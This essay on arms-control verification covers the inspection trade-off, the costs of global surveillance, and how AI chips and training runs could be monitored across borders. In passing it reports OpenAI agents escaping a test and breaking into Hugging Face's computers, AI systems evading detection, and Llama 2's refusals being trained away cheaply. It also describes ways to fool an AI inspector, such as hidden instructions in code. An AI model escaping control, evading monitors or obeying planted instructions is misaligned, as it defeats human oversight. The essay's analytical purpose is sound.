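Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse inspection mainly because of what inspectors would see besides evidence of compliance. Access open enough to prove compliance may also show an enemy how to attack. Fear of cheating does not fully explain these refusals, since a state that intends to comply could prove it by letting inspectors go anywhere.

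A simplified version of their model makes this clearer. Let t be the chance that monitoring reveals cheating. A state that cheats gains G if nobody notices and loses P if somebody does, so it will comply if

t > G/(G + P).

The same openness helps the monitoring state if it decides to attack. Suppose this advantage is worth a × t, and that keeping the agreement is worth V. The monitoring state will keep the agreement only if

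t < V/a.

With invented values of G = 60 and P = 40, t must be above 60 per cent. If V is 30 and a is 40, t must also be below 75 per cent, so any level between 60 and 75 per cent will work. If inspection reveals more about the country's defences, so that a is 60, t must be below 50 per cent, and no agreement is possible.

In Coe and Vaynman's full model, an agreement would always be possible if inspectors learned only whether a state was cheating, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other side would be no worse off militarily than without a deal, and both would save the cost of an arms race.

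In the 1990s, weapons inspectors in Iraq wanted to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there. The office that concealed his weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security. Since the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, a thorough inspection could have led to his death even if he had no weapons. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites tied to his security, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt.

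Coe and Vaynman's further claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off is doubtful. Inspectors did enter a presidential palace after they returned in late 2002, but the UN had to withdraw them in March 2003, before they had finished their work, because the United States was about to invade.

Their evidence from the years between the world wars is more convincing. Britain, the United States and other naval powers agreed to limit battleships, which take years to build and were easy for spies to count. They did not agree to limit armies or aircraft, which would have required inspectors. British ministers feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies the country had, and that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. Germany had to accept supervision after its defeat in 1918, but British and French officials overestimated how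 well it worked. The German army was secretly training pilots, and later tank crews, in the Soviet Union.

States have sometimes avoided the trade-off. In talks on medium-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower visits. At the Soviet missile factory where the Americans kept inspectors, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. The Soviet leadership's change of mind about the risk also helped, as it had decided that its generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. Vaynman's later book argues that new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

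A worldwide feed from everybody's freedom tag would make the trade-off severe, because it would show where soldiers sleep, which roads a president's bodyguards use and what a code clerk types. Tags on a submarine's crew could give away its position whenever they transmitted. If rivals could read the feed, they could find the submarines that each nuclear power relies on to retaliate. A system built to stop private killers would then help create what Bostrom calls a "safe first strike".

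Governments would therefore insist on exempting their armed forces, which have roughly 27 million members worldwide. On the earlier assumptions, that group would include about 27 potential attackers, and the yearly chance of a successful attack would be 2.7 per cent, about the same as if North Korea were left out. More seriously, the exemption would also cover weapons scientists, so the feed would miss most state programmes.

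A neutral body could watch the feed and pass on only warnings. Coe and Vaynman think this could avoid the trade-off in principle, but each government would have to trust the body to be impartial. The missile sensor would also be difficult to copy. It checked one narrow fact about a large metal object, whereas software meant to detect any preparation for mass killing has to examine nearly everything people do.

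### What it would cost

Bostrom suggests that if the High-tech Panopticon cost about $140 per person a year, the whole world could have it for less than 1 per cent of its GDP. The figure illustrates what falling prices might allow, and he does not build it up from the cost of cameras and wages. For 8.2 billion people, it comes to

$140 × 8.2 billion = $1.148 trillion a year.

That is just under 1 per cent of a world economy of about $120 trillion and more than two fifths of governments' military spending in 2024.

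Some of the money would pay officers to review alerts. If the software flagged each person once a month and an officer spent five minutes on each alert, the reviews would take 8.2 billion hours a year, or full-time work for about 4.6 million officers.

The surveillance system would cost more than 5,000 times as much as international nuclear inspection. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets aside €171.4 million (about $200 million) for verification in 2026, or between two and three cents for each person in the world. The system would also cost over 300 times the UN's regular budget for 2026, which IISD, a Canadian think tank, puts at $3.45 billion.

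Governments are reluctant to pay even for nuclear inspectors. They refused to let the IAEA's regular budget of €442.1 million rise with inflation in 2026. EU members complained in *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) that a series of such budgets amounted to real cuts, while the amount of nuclear material to inspect kept growing. IAEA members also pay late. *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* reports that they still owed €124.2 million, enough to fund almost nine months of inspections. If members of a worldwide surveillance system left the same share of its budget unpaid, it would lack the money to monitor 2.3 billion of the world's people.

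Surveillance would cost 1 per cent of GDP on average, but the share would vary widely between countries. Malawi has about 22 million people and a GDP of roughly $500 per person. At $140 per person, surveillance would cost it about $3.1 billion a year, or 28 per cent of its GDP, which is more than its government collects in taxes. Local officers would earn less than European ones, but cameras and computing would cost much the same. Most Malawians also have no electricity at home to charge a tag.

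Bostrom thinks the system might pay for itself by reducing crime and the cost of police, courts and prisons. That is plausible for a country that spends a lot on them, but Malawi spends too little on them to save $3 billion. Rich countries would have to pay for poor ones. More than 600 million people live in countries the World Bank classes as low-income, and watching them at $140 a person would cost at least $84 billion a year, about two fifths of all official aid in 2024. Donors will not pay that much per person for health care in Malawi's villages, so a Malawian minister could reasonably ask why they would pay it for surveillance.

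### Building the system before anyone needs it

Bostrom argues that governments may not have time to act if they wait until a dangerous technology appears before spending such sums. Somebody has to explain why an international agreement is necessary, answer objections, negotiate the details and set up the institutions. One reluctant country can delay all this for decades, and by the time it is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. Both superpowers knew throughout the Cold War that nuclear weapons could destroy them, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. Surveillance systems would also take years to build.

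Governments might get very little warning, however. Bostrom imagines that a laboratory publishes a result, and a week later a blogger explains how anyone could use it to kill on a huge scale. Governments would then have days or even hours to respond. They might have no time at all if people deny the danger until it is too late, or if nobody can explain it publicly without spreading the method. He therefore considers setting up the cameras and response teams in advance and leaving them mostly unused.

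The obvious objection is that worldwide monitoring would require building the equipment of a police state to meet a threat that may never exist. Bostrom himself calls it "turnkey totalitarianism" and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warns that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too tempting to anybody who later came to power. Bostrom's argument for building it also applies equally every year, because if a dangerous discovery might come without warning, the absence of any sign of one is never a reason to wait.

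Some simple algebra shows how much depends on guesswork. Let r be the yearly chance of a catastrophic discovery that arrives too fast for governments to respond, s the share of such catastrophes that a ready-made system would prevent, and D the harm from one. Let q be the yearly chance that somebody uses the system to set up a tyranny that would not otherwise have existed, and T the harm from that. Leaving aside the price, building early is worthwhile if

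rsD > qT.

If r is 0.1 per cent, s is one half and tyranny is a tenth as bad as the catastrophe, governments should build only if q is below 0.5 per cent. That threshold rises to 5 per cent if r is 1 per cent, and nobody knows r to within a factor of ten.

Bostrom also replies that a surveillance system built carefully in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny, because it could forestall one built recklessly during a panic. He thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might well support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. This is a serious point, but it assumes that the careful system would still be run carefully in a panic.

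The timing argument also weakens the case it is meant to support. If states need decades to agree on anything important, they will probably need decades to agree on a worldwide standby system, and they will have less reason to hurry while no danger is in sight. They can move fast after a shock, as when the Security Council made its general law against terrorist financing 17 days after the attacks of September 2001, although states took years to put it into practice. The argument is most persuasive for preparations that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as drafting emergency rules, and least persuasive for cameras in every home.

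### Smaller regimes and the gaps they leave

States could accept only some of these demands. Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures, such as tracking dangerous materials, checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff and raising biosecurity standards worldwide. He warns that these measures would protect against only some threats, and perhaps only for a time.

| Regime | What states give up | Main gaps |
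|---|---|---|
| Full regime | The last word on their police, secrets and defence | Plots the system misses, and misuse by whoever runs it |
| Shared minimum standards | Some freedom to set their own rules | Havens that do not enforce the rules, and state programmes |
| Monitoring of a few materials | Some commercial secrecy | Weapons made from common materials, and state programmes that hide behind permitted work |
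| Crisis-only powers | Control of one place for a short time | Plots nobody has noticed, and states that refuse when the moment comes |

Under shared minimum standards, every country would license laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, require sellers of DNA to check their customers, and keep an officer on duty to answer foreign warnings within hours. A democracy that would never allow cameras in homes could do all of this. These standards would close most of the gaps caused by looser rules and some of those caused by slow or poorly equipped police, but they would do little about a government that passes the laws and then protects a militia it finds useful.

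Monitoring a few materials means tracking scarce goods, such as bomb-grade uranium or DNA synthesis machines, from maker to user. This could work even where the police are weak, as long as plotters have to buy something from abroad. If such checks stopped nine attempts in ten everywhere, without any surveillance of people, the yearly chance of a successful attack would fall from near certainty to 56 per cent on the earlier assumptions. Neither these checks nor defences such as vaccines would be enough alone, but if the defences also contained nine releases in ten, the chance would fall to 8 per cent.

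Crisis-only powers would let an international team enter a particular building after a specific warning, perhaps for a few days and with the approval of several governments. They would help in the hypothetical plot across three countries if State A had discovered the workshop and State C's police were too slow or too weak to act. The World Health Organization has a mild version of such powers. Its director can declare an international health emergency over the objections of the country concerned, but cannot make any government follow the accompanying advice. A team with real powers of entry could still arrive too late, or be turned away at the border by a haven with a strong army. A great power could also turn the team away to protect its own weapons programme, so that programme would be about as safe from outsiders under any of the smaller regimes as it is now.

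## Monitoring AI computing across borders

Monitoring scarce materials may work better for AI than for biology, because advanced AI depends on chips that only a few companies can make. If governments could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI model, they would have less reason to watch everyone who might misuse one. Several researchers have therefore proposed monitoring chips and data centres instead of people.

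### Why chips look easier to watch

Developers train an AI model by using chips to process enormous amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. The largest training runs use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips at once. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's best ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, sells the most advanced machines for printing them. An authority could therefore start counting new chips at a handful of factories.

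Large data centres are also hard to hide. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. A hundred thousand of them need about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the cooling equipment and power lines.

AI chips differ from plutonium in that their operator can switch them from answering customers' questions to training a new model within minutes, so inspectors need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Monitoring chips protects people from private attackers only if building a dangerous model requires a large cluster and the attackers can't get a finished one.

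### Counting and locating chips

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location from the factory onwards. This needs no new technology, although Nvidia had sold millions of advanced chips before anyone kept such a register. Inspectors would not have to check every chip either. If a fraction f of a site's registered chips is missing and inspectors choose n at random, their chance of picking at least one missing chip is

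1 − (1 − f)^n.

If an owner has secretly sold 5,000 of its 100,000 chips, inspectors who sample 59 have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the sale. If it has sold 1,000, they need to sample 299 for the same chance.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes several ways to carry out such checks. Inspectors could tour a data centre by video, which is fairly well established. They could also tell the owner at short notice to send back a few randomly chosen chips. Nobody does this yet, and it is more intrusive because the owner has to remove working chips. But the owner could not pass this check with a photograph or a forged serial number.

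A less intrusive method limits where a chip can be by timing its replies to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key built into it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip can be at most 100t kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is within 500 kilometres by fibre. It cannot be in Guangzhou, 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. The method is therefore good at confirming that an honest owner's chip is where it should be. A slow or missing reply is only grounds for suspicion, because a busy network also causes delays and a smuggler can avoid the test by disconnecting the chip.

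The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require checks of this kind on exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia staff told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

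The bill might achieve less than its supporters hope. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), by Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives officials up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and includes "periodic on-site audits" among the methods they may choose. Rehman points out that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move things first.

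### Inspecting sites and training runs

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), on-site inspection is ready now, but it takes a lot of staff and cannot show what happens between visits. The survey also cites an auditing scheme whose top level combines short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. The scheme's designers judged that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

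To find out what chips did between visits, inspectors could use records of training runs. During training, a developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals, along with the code and data. Inspectors pick one interval at random and repeat that part of the training on their own chips. If the result matches the next saved copy, the record for that interval is probably genuine. They can also read the code for forbidden methods, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests. But the same calculation can come out slightly differently on different chips, and companies regard their code and data as their most valuable secrets.

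A developer could also keep genuine records of one run and say nothing about another. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes addressing this by monitoring the cable connecting a data centre to the outside world. Inspectors can store fingerprints of the traffic, which are short codes computed from the data that change if anyone alters it. They can do this without reading the traffic, and later check that the records an operator shows them match what passed through the cable.

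Inspectors could also limit how fast such cables carry data. A cable limited to about 4 megabytes a second could still carry a million words of output every second. But two groups of chips training a trillion-parameter model together in the usual way would have to exchange about 2 terabytes at every step, which would take nearly six days at that speed. Slow connections between groups of chips would therefore let them serve customers but not train a large model together.

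Better training methods weaken this check. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers showed that a method called DiLoCo let groups of chips train a small model while communicating 500 times less. If the method worked for the trillion-parameter model, the exchanges would add only about 17 minutes per step on average, and a run of 10,000 steps would take about four months. Inspectors would have to slow the cables further, which would eventually interfere with ordinary business.

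| Method | What it can show | Ready in late 2026? | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Yes, for new chips | Use unregistered chips |
| Random checks and returns | Whether registered chips are still there | Yes, if owners must cooperate | Keep the registered chips and add others elsewhere |
| Location by signal delay | That a chip is close to a known server | Probably, but untested on a large scale | Disconnect the chip |
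| On-site inspection | What hardware a site contains | Yes | Move chips before a visit |
| Records of training runs | What a declared run did | Partly | Train at an undeclared site |
| Monitoring of cables | Whether the records are complete | No, still research | Add a hidden connection |

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain advanced AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. That is probably true of declared data centres whose owners cooperate, but the methods that work today are much better at locating chips than at determining what they have computed.

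### Chips outside the system

Most non-participating states would be less of a problem for monitoring AI computing than they are for monitoring biological weapons. A country without chip factories must buy chips, smuggle them or rent time on someone else's, and each of these usually involves a company in a country that could take part.

Smuggling of AI chips is already substantial. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Sputnik, citing NBC. At about $40,000 per chip, including the server, that would buy some 62,000 chips. Sputnik adds that the Justice Department has described several other cases in which American AI chips reached China through intermediary companies. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, treats smuggling as a serious weakness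 in American export controls.

A customer can also rent chips without moving them. In November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. A location check would not catch these rentals, because the chips are where their owner said they would be, so the data centre has to find out who its customers are.

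China is the most important exception because it makes its own chips. It is still well behind in capacity. Suppose its largest data centre has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

All else being equal, a training run that takes the larger site a month would take the Chinese site about 14 months. That is a severe handicap in a race, but a government willing to wait could still train a single dangerous model. China could also shorten the wait by linking several sites.

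The gap may narrow. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy because it was trying to build its own, but was "probably many years behind". DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, has already adapted some of its models to run on Huawei's chips.

Export controls slow China down now, but they also make worldwide monitoring harder because they give China a reason to build a chip industry whose output no foreign registry records. No agreement could cover those chips unless China let inspectors into its factories.

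### Openly released models

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The best of these models are Chinese and are some months behind the best private ones. Once the weights are public, a plotter can run the model even in a monitored country, so it matters very little that some countries are unmonitored.

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. A single server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so it can run the model. Several copies of the file fit on a cheap hard disk, so no government could recall every copy.

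Safety training offers limited protection after release. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues retrained a version of Meta's Llama 2 to stop refusing harmful requests, using one chip and less than $200. Developers can do better by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In the 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text relevant to biological weapons. Their models then resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such text, though they could still use dangerous information if a user included it in the prompt. The models were small, and larger ones may be able to infer what the filter removed.

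Controls on training can prevent harm only if someone with the authority to block a model's release tests it first. If one government with enough chips declines to do this, its developers can supply models to the whole world. Preventing harm from open release therefore depends more on the least strict government than controlling training does. Theft has the same effect, since a stolen model spreads just as easily.

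There are good reasons not to ban open models altogether. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council that the company had relied on a Chinese model in its defence because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Delangue thinks the biggest danger is an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. This is a strong argument for releasing models that mainly help defenders, but it doesn't apply to a model that could help five people make a pathogen, because vaccines take much longer to distribute than software.

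### A treaty to stop superintelligence

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Five include tamper-proof cameras, and four include cryptographic proof of what a training run did. Only one, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would gather chips into monitored facilities.

Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until somebody knows how to do so safely. The main rules concern the number of operations in a training run:

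- Up to 10^22 operations, developers may train freely.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, they may train under monitoring.
- Above 10^24, nobody may train. OpenAI is thought to have used about 20 times this much for GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

The agreement would require owners to put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility, where inspectors would check that it ran existing models and did not train forbidden ones. Factories would have to report new chips. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide.

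The thresholds fit together fairly well. An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would take

10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years, to reach the upper limit. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring would therefore be very slow. But it would draw only about 22 kilowatts, as much as one public car charger, so nobody would find it by looking for large power lines.

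Larger secret sites are a greater worry. $2.5 billion might buy 62,000 chips, which could perform 10^24 operations in about 11 hours. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concedes that inspectors who review code at monitored clusters cannot prevent progress in secret data centres. It also reasonably argues that cheats would rather use the monitored clusters, since most of the computing power is there.

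A fixed limit also becomes weaker as methods improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for three years, a training run at the limit would achieve as much as one 23 times larger does today. The agreement would restrict research partly for this reason. But research can be done with only ideas and modest experiments, so to enforce a ban, governments would have to track skilled people and what they were working on. Chip monitoring was supposed to avoid much of this surveillance, which the American consultants of 1946 thought their own citizens would find obnoxious.

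People who doubt that superintelligence is near, or that it would be dangerous, object that the agreement would stop work that might cure diseases. Its supporters also have to explain what happens to a country that refuses to join. The proposal allows members to sabotage or destroy a dangerous project as a last resort, which would be very risky against a state with nuclear weapons. Scher and his colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but accept that the political will does not yet exist.

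### Military and intelligence computing

A state programme could use the same chips as a commercial one, but most current proposals would not cover it. The Chip Security Act concerns chips sent abroad, so it would not apply to the Pentagon's data centres in the United States. Proposals to test models before release have a similar gap, because an army that trains a model for its own use never has to release it.

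Scher and colleagues' agreement would have to cover government clusters, since a military exemption would allow the projects the agreement is meant to prevent. It would then face the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. An inspector inside an intelligence agency's data centre might learn which messages the agency can decrypt or whom it is watching. Even the amount of network traffic could reveal that an operation was under way. Governments might be more willing to let inspectors count chips from behind a screen than to show them code, but counting the chips would not show whether they were training a forbidden model.

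The United States and China have reached one agreement about military AI. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should be involved in any major military operation that uses AI. This could reduce the danger of an accidental war, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how it would work. Compliance would be extremely hard to verify, because a drone looks the same whether or not somebody has to approve its attacks, and an army could remove that requirement with a software update.

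### Where governments stood in late 2026

On 21 September 2026 the office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, the number of countries rose to 21 within a day, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa. The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain levels of capability.

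That falls well short of agreeing to inspections. Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the statement, so it lacked the support of the two countries whose consent matters most.

Two days later France convened a meeting of the UN Security Council, the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed a verification system through which states could assess each other's AI capabilities and check that they kept their promises, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier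 AI* (2026).

The American government opposed new international controls. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that its representative, Michael Kratsios, said worries about AI were no reason to constrain it with a "new global governance structure". Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", a position that *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts with Xi's. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. China can take that position more easily while the United States is blocking such oversight, and the position does not commit China to inspections. Russia's delegate said that each state should decide on controls for itself, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting.

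The two AI powers have been more willing to talk to each other. At a summit in Washington that week, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits in November, though Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the White House and the Chinese government describing the channel in almost identical words. Such a channel could help during a crisis, for example if an AI agent attacked a power grid and each side suspected the other, but it depends on what each government chooses to report.

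France, Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain went a little further on 9 November, together with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Prime Minister of Canada published, they promised a common framework for testing advanced models and a public collection of testing methods and results. They will publish only non-sensitive findings, so the collection will presumably leave out most of what a rival government would want to know.

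The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 (Stanciuc). His foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain would seek a single set of global safety standards (Borenstein and Peltz). The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, so it is a more useful forum than a group of governments that already agree. But it works by consensus and has no inspectors, and the American position in September gives little reason to expect that the G20 will create any.

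### AI as an inspector

AI might make inspection cheaper and less intrusive. Two governments could put an AI reviewer inside a sealed computer at the data centre instead of sending engineers to read a company's code. The reviewer would read all the code and records, report only whether it had found a violation, and then erase what it had read, which a human inspector can't do. This might nearly avoid Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because the other government would learn almost nothing else. If the reviewer gave one yes-or-no answer a week, it could pass on at most 52 bits a year, less than seven letters of ordinary text.

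Both governments would need good reasons to trust the reviewer. They would have to examine its weights and training data, since whoever built it might have trained it to ignore certain violations. They would also have to check the chips it ran on, perhaps by buying a batch on the open market and taking some apart at random. They could test the reviewer by planting violations in realistic records. If it caught 299 out of 299, they could be 95 per cent confident that it missed fewer than 1 per cent of violations like those.

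A determined government would look for violations unlike those. It might hide instructions to the reviewer in its code, or test violations on a copy of the reviewer until it found one that the copy missed. Two reviewers from different countries would be harder to fool. If each independently missed 10 per cent of violations, together they would miss 1 per cent, but models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. The reviewer might also misbehave without being manipulated. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that some companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection.

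For now, AI is probably most useful for sorting through records and identifying where human inspectors should look, because they can check a specific suspicion. If the AI finds nothing suspicious, that result deserves less confidence. The AI also can't review information that a government withholds, a weakness shared by the system Trump promised for the biological weapons treaty. Intelligence agencies would therefore still have to search for undeclared data centres.

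## The danger posed by a worldwide monitoring authority

An authority strong enough to search a secret data centre in the United States or China could also search any newspaper office or party headquarters in the world. A worldwide system, like a national one, would not restrain the body that runs it. If the authority could override every state, no government could inspect its laboratories, prosecute its officers or shelter people who fled from it. Critics therefore argue that closing every jurisdictional gap would create a worse one, because the authority would itself be a state actor that nobody could police.

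### Tabarrok's case against a global state

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technology, makes this argument in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022). He leaves freedom and privacy aside and argues that a global surveillance state would probably make catastrophe more likely, even if survival were all that mattered. His case has four premises:

1. Governments caused the deadliest man-made events in history.
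2. A world authority must first protect its own power, so it would crush dissent, blame scapegoats and hold back inventions that might create rivals.
3. It would want the most dangerous technologies for itself.
4. The power to solve a problem does not ensure that anyone will use it for that.

Some of the death tolls he gives for the first premise are too high:

| Event | Tabarrok's figure | Other estimates |
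|---|---|---|
| Mongol conquests | Perhaps over 10% of humanity | About 10% is near the top of the range, and relies on Chinese censuses that may have missed many survivors |
| Thirty Years War | Nearly half of the Holy Roman Empire | Mostly 15 to 35%, though some regions lost more than half |
| Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia | Executed nearly 20% of the population | A fifth to a quarter died, perhaps half of them by execution |
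| Communist China and the Soviet Union | Over 100 million together | About 85 million, including some 30 million in one famine |

The 85 million comes from the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter on totalitarianism in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which gives 65 million for Maoist China and 20 million for the Soviet Union. Both numbers come from *The Black Book of Communism* and are disputed. Two of the book's contributors complained that its editor was determined to reach a total of 100 million for all communist countries. Caplan's total exceeds 100 million only when he adds the 25 million civilians killed by Nazi Germany. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also gives a possible total of over 100 million, but it includes the Holocaust and Japanese war crimes.

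With these corrections, the premise is still mostly right, though there are exceptions. In nineteenth-century China, a religious sect began the Taiping Rebellion, which killed perhaps 20 million people or more. No government has come close to Bostrom's threshold for devastation either. He notes that 15 per cent of humanity is more than double the combined share that died in both world wars and the 1918 influenza.

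On the second premise, Tabarrok thinks at least 15 per cent of people would probably resent the authority strongly, so executing dissenters could itself be a catastrophe. But Caplan thinks totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and that the Soviet Union after Stalin kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. A world authority might therefore kill far fewer people than Tabarrok fears and still be almost impossible to remove. Tabarrok's point about inventions is stronger. In Europe, new merchants and industrialists eventually demanded a share of political power, so rulers who feared such demands would have reason to suppress even harmless technologies, possibly including some of the defences that would make surveillance less necessary.

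The third premise is only partly convincing. The authority would need AI to watch everyone and weapons to deter rebels, and Bostrom himself suggests that it might keep a nuclear arsenal. But it would have no foreign rival to race against, and a contagious disease is a poor weapon against rebels living among its own population. If ten states ran weapons programmes with equal risks, as assumed earlier, an authority that replaced them with one of its own would reduce the total risk unless its programme was more than ten times as dangerous as each of theirs. Its programme might be that dangerous, because nobody could retaliate or inspect it. Tabarrok also wrote that AI safety researchers all agree it would be disastrous to let an AI watch most of humanity and send armed police, but he conceded when a reader objected that he had not surveyed them.

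To support the fourth premise, he points out that nearly every country subsidises farming because a small group gains a lot while everyone else loses a little, even though economists have long known that the subsidies are wasteful. A larger state makes such deals easier. A subsidy of $8.2 billion costs each person $100 a year in a country of 82 million, but only $1 if the whole world pays. This shows that a world government could waste a great deal of money, but it is weaker evidence that officials would neglect a pandemic, which could kill them too. They might still fail to notice the danger. Caplan observes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade.

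Tabarrok allows for some international control. He accepts that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons, and that somewhat more policing of the riskiest technologies could help.

### Foreign states as a check on tyranny

The main totalitarian governments of the twentieth century did not last long, but Caplan thinks they could have. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their governments were most secure while millions were starving. Their weakness was succession, because later leaders such as Khrushchev, Deng and Gorbachev relaxed the system from within. Caplan thinks the most important reason they did so was probably that officials could see richer and happier countries abroad. A government can shut foreign influence out, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it then falls behind in science, wealth and arms until its neighbours can overwhelm it. A world government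 would not have this problem, because there would be no other countries to envy or fall behind.

Outside states also help more directly. Foreign armies removed the Nazis in 1945 and the Khmer Rouge in 1979. Vladimir Pasechnik could expose the Soviet biological weapons programme because he could defect to Britain. Ordinary people also need somewhere to go, and the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* warns that they could not "vote with their feet" against a government that ruled everywhere. Separate jurisdictions therefore protect people even though they leave gaps in surveillance, since a border that keeps State A's police out of a plotter's workshop can also keep a dictator's police away from a refugee.

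The evidence for this is limited. Caplan counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. North Korea has survived since 1948 beside a much richer South Korea, with Chinese help and now with nuclear weapons, so foreign states can prop up a tyranny as well as undermine it. Caplan also takes seriously George Orwell's idea that a few totalitarian states could keep one another in power by serving as enemies.

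Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not decrease, and 25 per cent if it drops to one. He admits that these are guesses, but they show how strongly he thinks the risk depends on whether other countries exist. He doesn't think better surveillance alone would make totalitarianism last longer, because the main threat to such governments comes from secret sceptics at the top, whom cameras do little to expose.

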